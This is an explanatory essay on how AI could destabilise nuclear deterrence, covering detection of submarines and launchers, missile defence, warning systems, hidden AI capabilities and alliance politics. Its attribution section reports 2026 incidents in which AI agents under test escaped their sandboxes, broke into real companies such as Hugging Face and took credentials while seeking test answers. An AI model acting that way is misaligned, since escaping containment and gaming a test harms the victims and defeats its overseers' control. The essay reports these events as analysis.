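An attacker needs to find every submarine at once. If it had a 95% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would get all ten only about 60% of the time. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Against a state with a single submarine at sea, the same attacker would succeed 95% of the time. But a real breakthrough in detection would probably work against all ten boats or none, which would raise the attacker's chance of sinking all ten above 60%.

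### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Drones can watch an area for much longer than a passing satellite can, and software can combine their pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow vehicles in near real time. Pimpale argues that the radar satellites used to look for submarines would also find trucks.

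Horowitz replies that an attacker who has located a launcher still has to destroy it. The attacker has to pass the location to a weapon, launch the weapon and wait for it to arrive. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, a truck carrying a launcher at 40 kilometres an hour would travel almost 7 kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking the truck and correct the missile's aim in flight, and do the same for every other launcher while the crews tried to hide. AI makes this more plausible than it was, but a strike on dozens of launchers could still go wrong in many ways.

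Silos are fixed targets protected by reinforced concrete. That protection worked well when missiles often missed by hundreds of metres. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that modern missiles are far more accurate than those of the Cold War, and Pimpale expects errors to shrink to a few metres. Small warheads could then destroy silos with little fallout. Pimpale estimates that such an attack could kill tens of thousands of people, where older plans implied millions of deaths, and fears that the lower toll would weaken the taboo against nuclear use. The one remaining advantage of silos is that their missiles can be launched quickly if someone gives the order in time.

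### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker that could not find all of its rival's weapons might try to stop its rival from using them. Nuclear forces depend on early-warning sensors, communications links and command posts, and AI has become good at finding flaws in software. Even Pimpale, who takes a large AI lead very seriously, thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack warning systems outright. Pimpale considers it more realistic to confuse or delay them, and cites the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model has found as a sign of what is coming.

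There is little public evidence on how well such an attack would work, because governments keep the design of these networks secret. A cautious attacker would also have to worry about backups. According to most accounts, if Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War, detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. But against such a system, silencing the leadership could cause the retaliation that the attacker hoped to prevent.

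A small intrusion could also be dangerous. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer warn that an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite with both nuclear and conventional uses could cause this kind of inadvertent escalation.

### Golden Dome and the price of interceptors

Missile defence can lower the threshold for striking first, even though an interceptor kills nobody on the ground, because it can stop a larger share of a weakened retaliation than of a full attack. A defence that can stop 50 warheads makes little difference against an all-out attack with 300, because 250 get through. But if the state that owns it strikes first and only 60 of the rival's warheads survive to be fired back, the defence stops all but 10. If damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, F/S drops from 20% to 4%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that both superpowers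 saw during the Cold War that missile defences could upset the balance in this way.

Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is now pursuing, has revived the issue. Pimpale compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s proposal to station interceptors in orbit, which the United States abandoned over its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this by automating the engineering and paperwork that make aerospace products expensive. If an interceptor cost $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack.

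The argument is sound, but the numbers are optimistic. Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. The article's financial figures also fall short of a tenfold saving. At two American launch companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, where Pimpale's best example is a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

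Missiles also have a physical advantage over defenses. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object down, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and an interceptor may target the wrong one. AI could help tell them apart, but the other side can use AI to design better decoys. An interceptor in orbit can avoid this problem by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, but the engine burns for only a few minutes. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, and very few would be close enough at the right moment, so such a system needs tens of thousands of them. Rivals would see them being launched over several years and have time to build more missiles, or weapons that avoid the shield. Russia says it is developing one such weapon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called the Poseidon.

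### Why small arsenals feel it most

Schelling worked through an example in which the number of missiles an attacker needs grows faster than the force it is attacking. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker has to destroy three-quarters of them and needs more than 800. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400.

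Better targeting undoes much of this, though the state with 200 missiles had little margin even before the improvement. If each attacking missile had a 90% chance of success, the attacker would need fewer than 800 missiles against the largest of these forces and only about 110 against the smallest.

Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI reach a similar conclusion about real arsenals. They expect large and varied forces to stay fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to deal with submarines, silo fields and many airbases at the same time. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. China is somewhere in between. They think it is building up its arsenal probably in part because it worries about American conventional weapons, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous.

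A government that doubts its forces would survive an attack can build more, but that takes years. Using its existing forces differently is quicker, but the quicker methods all carry a risk of accident.

One is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead lands. It saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it makes the decision depend on the sensors, as in the Petrov case. Schelling's 1960 *Meteors, Mischief, and War* warned against forces that go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch this way. China and India have usually stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which makes a hasty launch harder. The states most tempted by launch on warning would also have trouble doing it well. North Korea and Pakistan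 have no network of warning satellites, and missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes.

AI might make warning systems better. Horowitz argues that software which recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists more accurate early warning among the arguments for automation. But there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so developers have to train such software on simulated ones, and an enemy may try to fool it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adds that faster analysis leads people to expect a faster response. The time saved may therefore give rocket crews longer to prepare a launch rather than give the president longer to decide.

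Even a very accurate warning system can mislead a government in a crisis. Suppose software detects 99% of a rival's real preparations to strike and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is perhaps one in 100,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance that the threat is real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in 1,000, and the same alarm would mean about a 50% chance. A government that would strike first only if the chance were at least 60% would wait for more evidence, but it would strike without waiting if its threshold had fallen to 20%.

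Dispersal is safer in some ways, because a force is much harder to destroy once its trucks have left their garrisons and its submarines have put to sea. But a country preparing to attack would do the same, so a rival watching by satellite may conclude that war is close. Dispersal also puts more crews on ordinary roads with live warheads, where accidents and theft are harder to prevent.

A leader who fears being killed in the first minutes may also authorize officers to fire in some circumstances without a further order. Horowitz thinks the growing speed of conventional war could lead governments to do this, since they may fear losing before they have had time to decide anything. Every officer with that authority is another person who might misread events, as the captain of B-59 did. An authoritarian ruler may trust machines more than officers and prefer to automate, but may also dislike giving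 up control to either, so the ruler's choice is hard to predict.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible, because humans have less control. Schelling had made a similar point about threats that leave something to chance. Other states will be afraid to attack a state that cannot be sure of holding itself back, but such a state is also more likely to start a war by mistake. A weak state might accept that risk in order to deter an attack.

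### Horowitz's case for confidence

Horowitz predicts more generally that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A confident state gains little from an automatic trigger and would have to accept its faults, while a state that expects to lose its forces in the first hour may think those faults worth accepting.

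As evidence, Horowitz notes that American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted a crew on board the B-21 bomber, then in development, because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be the most tempted by automation. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nobody has agreed what that means in practice.

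This is more a prediction than a finding, and Horowitz says the evidence to settle it does not exist yet. Russia is a difficult case because it has the world's largest usable stockpile, so confidence cannot simply mean having many warheads. Horowitz attributes the Russian case to conventional weakness, which is plausible. But if analysts infer a state's confidence from how cautiously it behaves, no behavior could disprove the theory. A fair test would need separate evidence of what leaders believed about their own forces, such as internal assessments or spending on protection.

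Confidence in the software matters as well as confidence in the missiles. Horowitz expects armed forces to trust AI too much, then too little, before their expectations match what it can do. The first period is the most dangerous, because a vulnerable state that automated its warning system then would be relying on the software most heavily at the time it understood it least.

If Horowitz is right, a strong state has a selfish reason to want its rival to feel secure. American sensors that threatened North Korea's missiles might save American cities in a war, but they would also give North Korea a reason to put those missiles on a faster and less reliable trigger. In 1960, Ellsberg saw a related problem in a plan to station fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to deterrence, because a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them. But they would have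 made an American first strike more effective, and so lowered the critical risk on both sides.

### Doubt is enough

F, S and p are all beliefs, because no government has measured them in a nuclear war. AI can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't make a disarming strike possible, as long as one side thinks AI might have made one possible.

An AI system for finding nuclear weapons could also frighten the country it is aimed at even if it is too unreliable for its owner to use, because the two sides need different amounts of proof. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A sensible president would doubt it, because one missed submarine could destroy several cities. Chinese leaders could not count on that doubt, and even a modest chance that the system worked might lead them to disperse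 their missiles or prepare to launch on warning.

Pimpale expects this to begin well before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. Governments that believed a rival was developing the ability to carry out a disarming strike would enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. They might also consider attacking before the rival gained its advantage, but that motive is preventive and follows a different logic.

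In principle, a state can reassure a rival that fears a surprise attack. Schelling advised that a state should sometimes reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, as long as the rival can see it doing so. His example was placing missiles far from the other side's, which at the time would have made them less accurate against hardened targets. A rival can use satellites to see where a missile base is, but not whether a navy has trained a better model for tracking submarines.

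## Why is AI power harder to judge than a nuclear arsenal?

Officials and scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear age for lessons about governing AI. The usual reasons given for the comparison are the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the strategic value of both technologies. That much of the comparison holds. The United States and China compete over AI as the United States and the Soviet Union competed over missiles, and in a crisis leaders may again have to decide quickly on evidence they cannot check.

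The same works describe large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is mostly software that private companies build, it changes very fast, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Scholars tend to avoid the phrase "arms race" for the competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy. Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is still worth making, because learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is useful. The differences matter for miscalculation because governments can estimate a rival's nuclear forces from several kinds of evidence that are weaker or missing for AI.

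### Counting chips and counting missiles

Estimates of nuclear arsenals have often been wrong. American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s were many times too high, and in 1962 American intelligence missed the warheads in Cuba. But missiles need launchers, bases and crews, which satellites can photograph. After decades of watching, a government is unlikely to discover that its rival has ten times as many missiles as expected.

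Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to a nuclear arsenal, but they are hard to count. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China spans a very wide range. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. Baker, whom Hatz also cites, is more hopeful and argues that checks on hardware could make an AI treaty about as verifiable as some nuclear ones. Such checks would help enforce a limit on chips but would not reveal what a rival had discovered with the chips it was allowed.

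The same data centre can serve customers one day and help track submarines the next. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long its government would need to turn that computing power to national purposes. The time needed could reverse a ranking based on total computing power. Suppose one country has seven units of computing power but can redirect only 10% of it in the first month of a crisis, while another has one unit and can redirect 80%. The second country would have slightly more to use that month, 0.8 units against 0.7, even though an accurate count of chips would rank it far behind.

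### Abilities that the owner has to discover

Engineers can calculate roughly what a warhead of a given size would do to a city, and the nuclear powers have carried out about 2,000 tests. AI developers learn what a model can do mainly by trying it. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail at a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when given much more computing power to reason with, so a failed test may mean only that the testers stopped too soon. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers are torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers".

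A government can show off a missile without weakening it. But if a government proved that it could get into a rival's network, the rival would look for the flaw and repair it. The government therefore has good reason to hide this capability, and a rival can't be deterred by a capability it doesn't know about.

Unlike nuclear weapons, the leading AI models belong to companies rather than governments, so even a government may be unsure how much of its country's AI power it can use. In June 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American networks, lost access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software. According to an official's account relayed by Defense One (2026), the agency's test teams had been allowed to use Mythos only through an Anthropic programme for selected organisations. By then the programme had grown to about 150 organisations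 in more than 15 countries.

Public releases are a poor guide too, and a rival that relied on them would underestimate American AI. That same month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration has also rejected or pulled back several models, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026).

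### Estimates that go out of date

The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, which gives rivals years to notice and respond. AI can upset forecasts much faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, gives the example of predicting protein shapes. For the most complex proteins, accuracy rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. An analyst who extended that trend in 2016 would have expected scientists to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached within a few years.

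Capabilities also spread. Defense One reported that by August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing number of models with strong cyber abilities. Unlike a stolen warhead, a copied model is still in its owner's hands, so the owner may never discover the theft. Ideas leak too, even when the files stay secure. Ord, in another work that Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expects rival AI teams to stay close behind the leader even if it keeps its work as secret as Los Alamos did.

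The faster AI capabilities spread between states, the less time any state stays ahead. An estimate of the gap can therefore be out of date before it reaches a leader, and doubt about who is ahead can become a motive for attack.

### What AI adds to destructive power

AI adds to destructive power mostly by making existing kinds of attack cheaper, faster or available to more people. The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. In July 2026 an AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion by itself into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks, such as writing code or phishing emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The system took credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the public models. AI-run attacks that cause a long blackout or cut off a nuclear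 command post have so far only been forecast.

There is less evidence about biological weapons. In 2025, Generous and colleagues saw early signs that AI could help people create pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but they cited no attack. They judged that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but warned that this might be true only of the technology at the time. Models have improved a great deal since.

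Cheap weapons have already changed the war in Ukraine. Pruet and colleagues note that uncrewed systems and digital operations there have made large, expensive weapons look more vulnerable. Drones have demonstrably had this effect, but it is harder to say how much of it comes from AI. Some of the experts they interviewed fear that AI will make war politically easier by letting leaders risk machines instead of soldiers. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how leaders will behave.

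None of this could damage a city as badly as one nuclear warhead can. But a government that sees a missile coming knows roughly how bad the damage could be. If it finds an intruder in its power grid, it may not know whether it faces a nuisance or the start of a war.

### Discoveries that nobody outside can see

AI also makes it cheaper to search for new weapons and new weaknesses, which Generous and colleagues illustrate with code-breaking. Six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, cost $1.44 million a year, and in that time a very efficient team might produce one promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new methods for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents' ideas could be more than four million times less likely to succeed and still be better value. This applies only to problems whose answers are cheap to check, which include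 code-breaking and, according to the paper, some ways of finding submarines.

Large scientific projects used to need many people, which made them partly visible. Pruet and colleagues think a discovery made in a small data centre could be essentially impossible to see from outside. Governments also hid discoveries before AI. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, the method behind much of today's online security, and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it.

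A rival's silence is weak evidence that the rival has not made a breakthrough. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has made one, and that a state with a breakthrough would hide it nine times out of ten. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 18%.

The cryptography findings of late 2026 are a real example. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the American government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the findings stayed secret for months.

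*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes two statements the government issued on 2 December. In the first, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. In the second, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

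Many people took in only the alarming half. Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were no longer secure, as Segal notes in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, and the price of bitcoin fell. Tangermann's (2026) article was headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although its text acknowledged that no AI company had announced such a breakthrough. In China, the Beijing Daily opened its report with the "major threat" that the companies' research might pose to some widely used encryption.

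The same thing could happen in the other direction. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that researchers in Finland and China used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. The weaknesses were in proposed Chinese standards that nobody yet relied on, and the exercise was meant to find them. An American who read only the headline might think China was breaking into the world's communications.

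On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The findings did not affect the main American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. This secrecy was reasonable, since a full account would help attackers. But a foreign government still could not tell which systems were weak, how much computing power an attack would need, or whether anyone had already developed one.

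Beijing could not be sure whether the cryptography research had stopped. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause it and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An analyst in Beijing could take the reported request as a sign of restraint, or conclude that the NSA was taking over a promising weapon.

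Either mistake about the findings could be dangerous in a crisis. If Chinese commanders believed the United States could read or forge their messages, they might distrust real orders and warnings, or give officers more freedom to act alone. If they wrongly believed their networks were safe, they might act on a forged message. There is no public evidence that the findings affect China's military networks, but the NSA thought the danger serious enough to warn the operators of American military networks.

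A rival may learn more about AI power from actions than from statements. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The move is expensive and disruptive, so a rival can reasonably infer that people who know the details are worried. But the rival can't tell whether they are worried about what the United States can do or about what China might find.

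Generous and colleagues propose that the United States run its own large-scale search for AI-made threats, because it cannot otherwise know what a rival might find. This makes sense as advice to one government, but the search would produce the same capabilities it was meant to warn about, and a rival would have only America's word that the purpose was defensive. This is a security dilemma in which neither side can see what the other has built.

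### Accident or attack?

Satellites can detect a missile launch, and scientists can study the debris of a nuclear explosion for clues to its origin. Generous and colleagues argue that this helps deter a nuclear attack, because the attacker cannot expect to go unpunished. Cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons are harder to trace, and an attacker could use AI to spread false accounts of who was responsible. The break-ins of 2026 added another difficulty, because nobody had ordered them.

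On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in it had detected a few days earlier. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, which a spy agency might also have wanted. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking skill and had escaped their closed test environment to look for the answers, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

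Anthropic disclosed four similar accidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

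If the victim had been a Chinese company with military customers, investigators in Beijing might have found an American model, American computers and great technical skill, all of which would fit an NSA operation as well as a runaway test. They would have learned more from what the intruder looked for, since an agent looking for test answers has no use for military secrets. But investigators rarely reconstruct everything an intruder did, and an agent that searches widely for test answers may also open sensitive files.

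An admission from the American company would help Chinese officials, but less than it helped Hugging Face, because an American spy agency might use the same story to cover an attack. Suppose the officials start with even odds between an accident and an attack. They think a company would admit to 80% of accidents, and that the Americans would falsely claim an accident after 40% of attacks. An admission would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 67%. Each real accident makes the problem worse, because it makes the cover story more believable and so more tempting to use.

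AI can also help investigators. Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the intrusion largely with AI. The safety guardrails on leading models blocked some of the analysis, according to Axios, so the company turned to GLM, a Chinese model. Hugging Face learned how the break-in had happened, but the public learned who was behind it from OpenAI. The first account was also incomplete. In September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been probing the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

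Getting from detection to a public answer took about a week, which is fast for a cyber investigation. But the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted only four days. A state without strong AI or skilled investigators would need longer, or would have to trust evidence from a great power that might itself be a suspect. A channel for reporting such accidents would help most if the responsible government used it before the victim decided whom to blame.

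### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

During the Cold War, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that digital technology has made it more plausible, because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could tamper with a country's early-warning system or spread false information during a crisis. Johnson thinks a third party could exploit leaders' tendency to make quick, intuitive judgements when they have too much information and too little time.

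His example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The episode shows that a senior official can believe a fake report and answer it with a nuclear threat. But Israel and Pakistan were not in a military crisis, so there was time for a denial.

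The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more worrying precedent, although AI did not start it. India blamed Pakistan for the attack in Kashmir that led to the fighting. If the gunmen acted on their own, a few men with rifles provoked a clash between two nuclear states. Both governments still stopped well short of nuclear war.

Johnson concedes that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early-warning satellites and radars, but he expects AI to make such attacks easier. The 2026 break-ins support him somewhat, because they show that agents can carry out a complex intrusion without a person directing each step. But Hugging Face is not a nuclear command system, and a false warning would still have to convince people with other sources of information, which the one in Petrov's bunker failed to do in 1983.

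Better attribution makes a plot by a state less attractive, because a government that was caught would make enemies of two nuclear powers. It is less likely to deter a group that expects to die or has no territory to lose. Attribution may also come too late if the two powers are already on alert and each expects the other to attack. Catalytic nuclear war therefore seems very unlikely in quiet times. The more realistic danger is that a third party worsens an existing crisis, when both sides already have a suspect in mind.

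Johnson's third party acts on purpose, but the agents in the July break-in were only trying to pass a test. If such agents broke into a military network during a crisis, the threat of being caught would not have prevented it, because no person would have decided to attack.

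## Do rival blocs misread each other more often?

A government that finds an intruder in its networks will probably suspect a country it already regards as an enemy. If states are divided into two camps, most states in each camp will suspect the same rival. Polarisation could therefore make mistakes more common. But it also leaves leaders with less to guess about, because they know who their enemies are. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about which effect is stronger.

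### How camps could cause mistakes

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they feel sure of the belief. In one experiment he cited, people took longer to recognise playing cards that had the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. In another, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did.

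Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Evidence about a rival's intentions can nearly always be read in more than one way, and it would be foolish to abandon a well-supported theory whenever a fact doesn't fit it. Even Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, did not weigh each new Nazi action with an open mind.

In a polarised world, the belief that the other camp is hostile is likely to shape how leaders interpret everything else. Jervis thought leaders tend to overestimate other states' hostility anyway, so this belief would make that error worse. It would also make them less likely to underestimate hostility, as Neville Chamberlain did with Hitler.

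Contacts across the divide might correct some of these mistakes. Jervis argued that messages are easy to misunderstand when the sender and the receiver have different information. In November 1941 officials in Washington warned the American commander at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but he took it to mean sabotage. The officials wrongly believed that he had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack look possible.

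If people within one army can misread each other, rivals who seldom talk can do so more easily. Leaders make matters worse by assuming that their own intentions are clear, as Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception*. But friendly states also misread each other. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt played up a quarrel with Japan, hoping that Britain would restrain the Japanese, but the British decided that Washington needed the warning instead.

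Polarisation also leaves fewer go-betweens. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) describes how a state outside both camps can offer a place to meet, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. American officials could carry messages between India and Pakistan in May 2025 because both governments were willing to talk to them.

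Leaders who appear soft may suffer politically at home. Jervis suggested that politics may require leaders to voice fewer doubts about a policy than they have. If so, a rival hears only the confident version. Leaders can sometimes be more flexible in private. Kennedy helped end the Cuban crisis by promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but he insisted on keeping the promise secret. For years, the public could believe that firmness alone had ended the crisis.

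### July 1914

Alliances can turn a quarrel between two governments into a war among many, and July 1914 is the usual example. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. On 5 July Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, a promise historians call the blank cheque. Austria-Hungary made harsh demands, rejected Serbia's conciliatory reply and prepared to invade. Russia mobilised, Germany put its war plan into effect, and within days most of Europe's great powers were fighting.

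Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, attributed this to how much the allies needed each other. Without Austria-Hungary, Germany would have been alone in the middle of Europe, so it had to follow its ally. Russia could not let France be defeated either. In such alliances, Waltz argued, the weaker or more adventurous member is likely to set policy in a crisis.

In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. They tried to present the United States with a fait accompli, much as Austria-Hungary had done to Germany. But the United States was in a much stronger position than Germany had been, because its security depended far less on Britain and France than theirs did on the United States. It could therefore oppose them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain.

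Several historians doubt that Austria-Hungary simply dragged Germany into the war. William Mulligan writes in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, accepted the risk of a European war and thought that, if it had to come, 1914 was better than several years later. On 5 July he did not think such a war was probable. When it became probable in late July, he and Kaiser Wilhelm II tried and failed to amend Germany's promise of support. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) also calls the chancellor's policy a calculated risk. Bethmann Hollweg said in 1918 that Germany's isolation and its ally's decline had forced it into "a policy of utmost risk".

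Keir Lieber goes further in *The New History of World War I*, arguing from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent. In his account, they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and fear that their enemies would move first was not why they attacked. Some had wanted war for a while. An admiral's diary, quoted in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), describes a meeting of German leaders in December 1912 at which the chief of the General Staff called for war "the sooner the better".

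If Bethmann Hollweg gambled and misjudged the odds, 1914 was still a war by miscalculation, though hardly an innocent one. Misjudgement explains much less of the war if Lieber is right. A contributor to a forum run by the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF finds it unsurprising that leaders at the time failed to understand each other, since historians still cannot agree after a century.

Whichever account is right, the alliances helped spread a Balkan quarrel across Europe. Blocs can therefore make a war more destructive even if they don't cause anyone to misread a rival.

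### Two great powers or several?

Waltz thought two great powers judge each other better than five or six do. Two powers form one pair, while five form ten, and each of the five has four others to watch, any of which may change sides. Leaders can then hope, as Bethmann Hollweg and Hitler both did, that their opponents will not unite. With only two great powers, each knows where the threat is and responds quickly.

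Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They expected a world of several powers to be safer, because an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, which keeps hostility from hardening. They also thought divided attention would help, since a state with four rivals cannot put all its effort into an arms race with one of them.

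Waltz conceded that a two-power world is prone to overreaction. He thought this a lesser evil than miscalculation because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps causes limited wars. But a government that overreacts because it has overestimated its rival's hostility has also miscalculated, and the limited war in Korea probably killed more than two million people. Waltz's confidence also depended on both superpowers having nuclear weapons and neither being able to disarm the other.

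Wayman showed how both theories could be right if how power is distributed is separate from how states divide into camps. His examples from European history cover all four possible combinations.

| | Two dominant powers | Several comparable powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Two tight camps** | Early 1950s | Second World War |
| **Looser, overlapping ties** | Early 1970s | Between the First World War and Hitler's rise |

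Waltz, who focuses mainly on power, argues that when the two strongest states can defend themselves without help, they can refuse to follow a reckless ally, and wars tend to stay small. Deutsch and Singer focus mainly on camps and expect fewer disputes to end in war when many states have ties to both sides. If both arguments are right, the safest of the four combinations is two dominant powers with loose camps, as in the early 1970s.

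Overlapping ties can also do harm. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which faced Arab dislike of its communism and won favour with militant Arab states by arming them against Israel.

### What the statistics can support

Wayman tested both ideas on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, when there were between four and eight at any time. He took measurements about every five years and compared them with the fighting that followed. He measured power by the share of all the major powers' capabilities that the top two held. To measure camps, he counted each defence bloc, and each power outside a bloc, as one pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. Six powers in two blocs of three would score 2/6, or 0.33, and six powers without any blocs would score 1.

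The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so they are best kept separate. Three-quarters of the wars were small when the top two powers held more than half of the capabilities, while three-quarters were large, including both world wars, when they held less. But wars were no more frequent in those years, which made up 34% of the period and had 27% of the wars. This supports Waltz on the size of wars, but not on how often they start.

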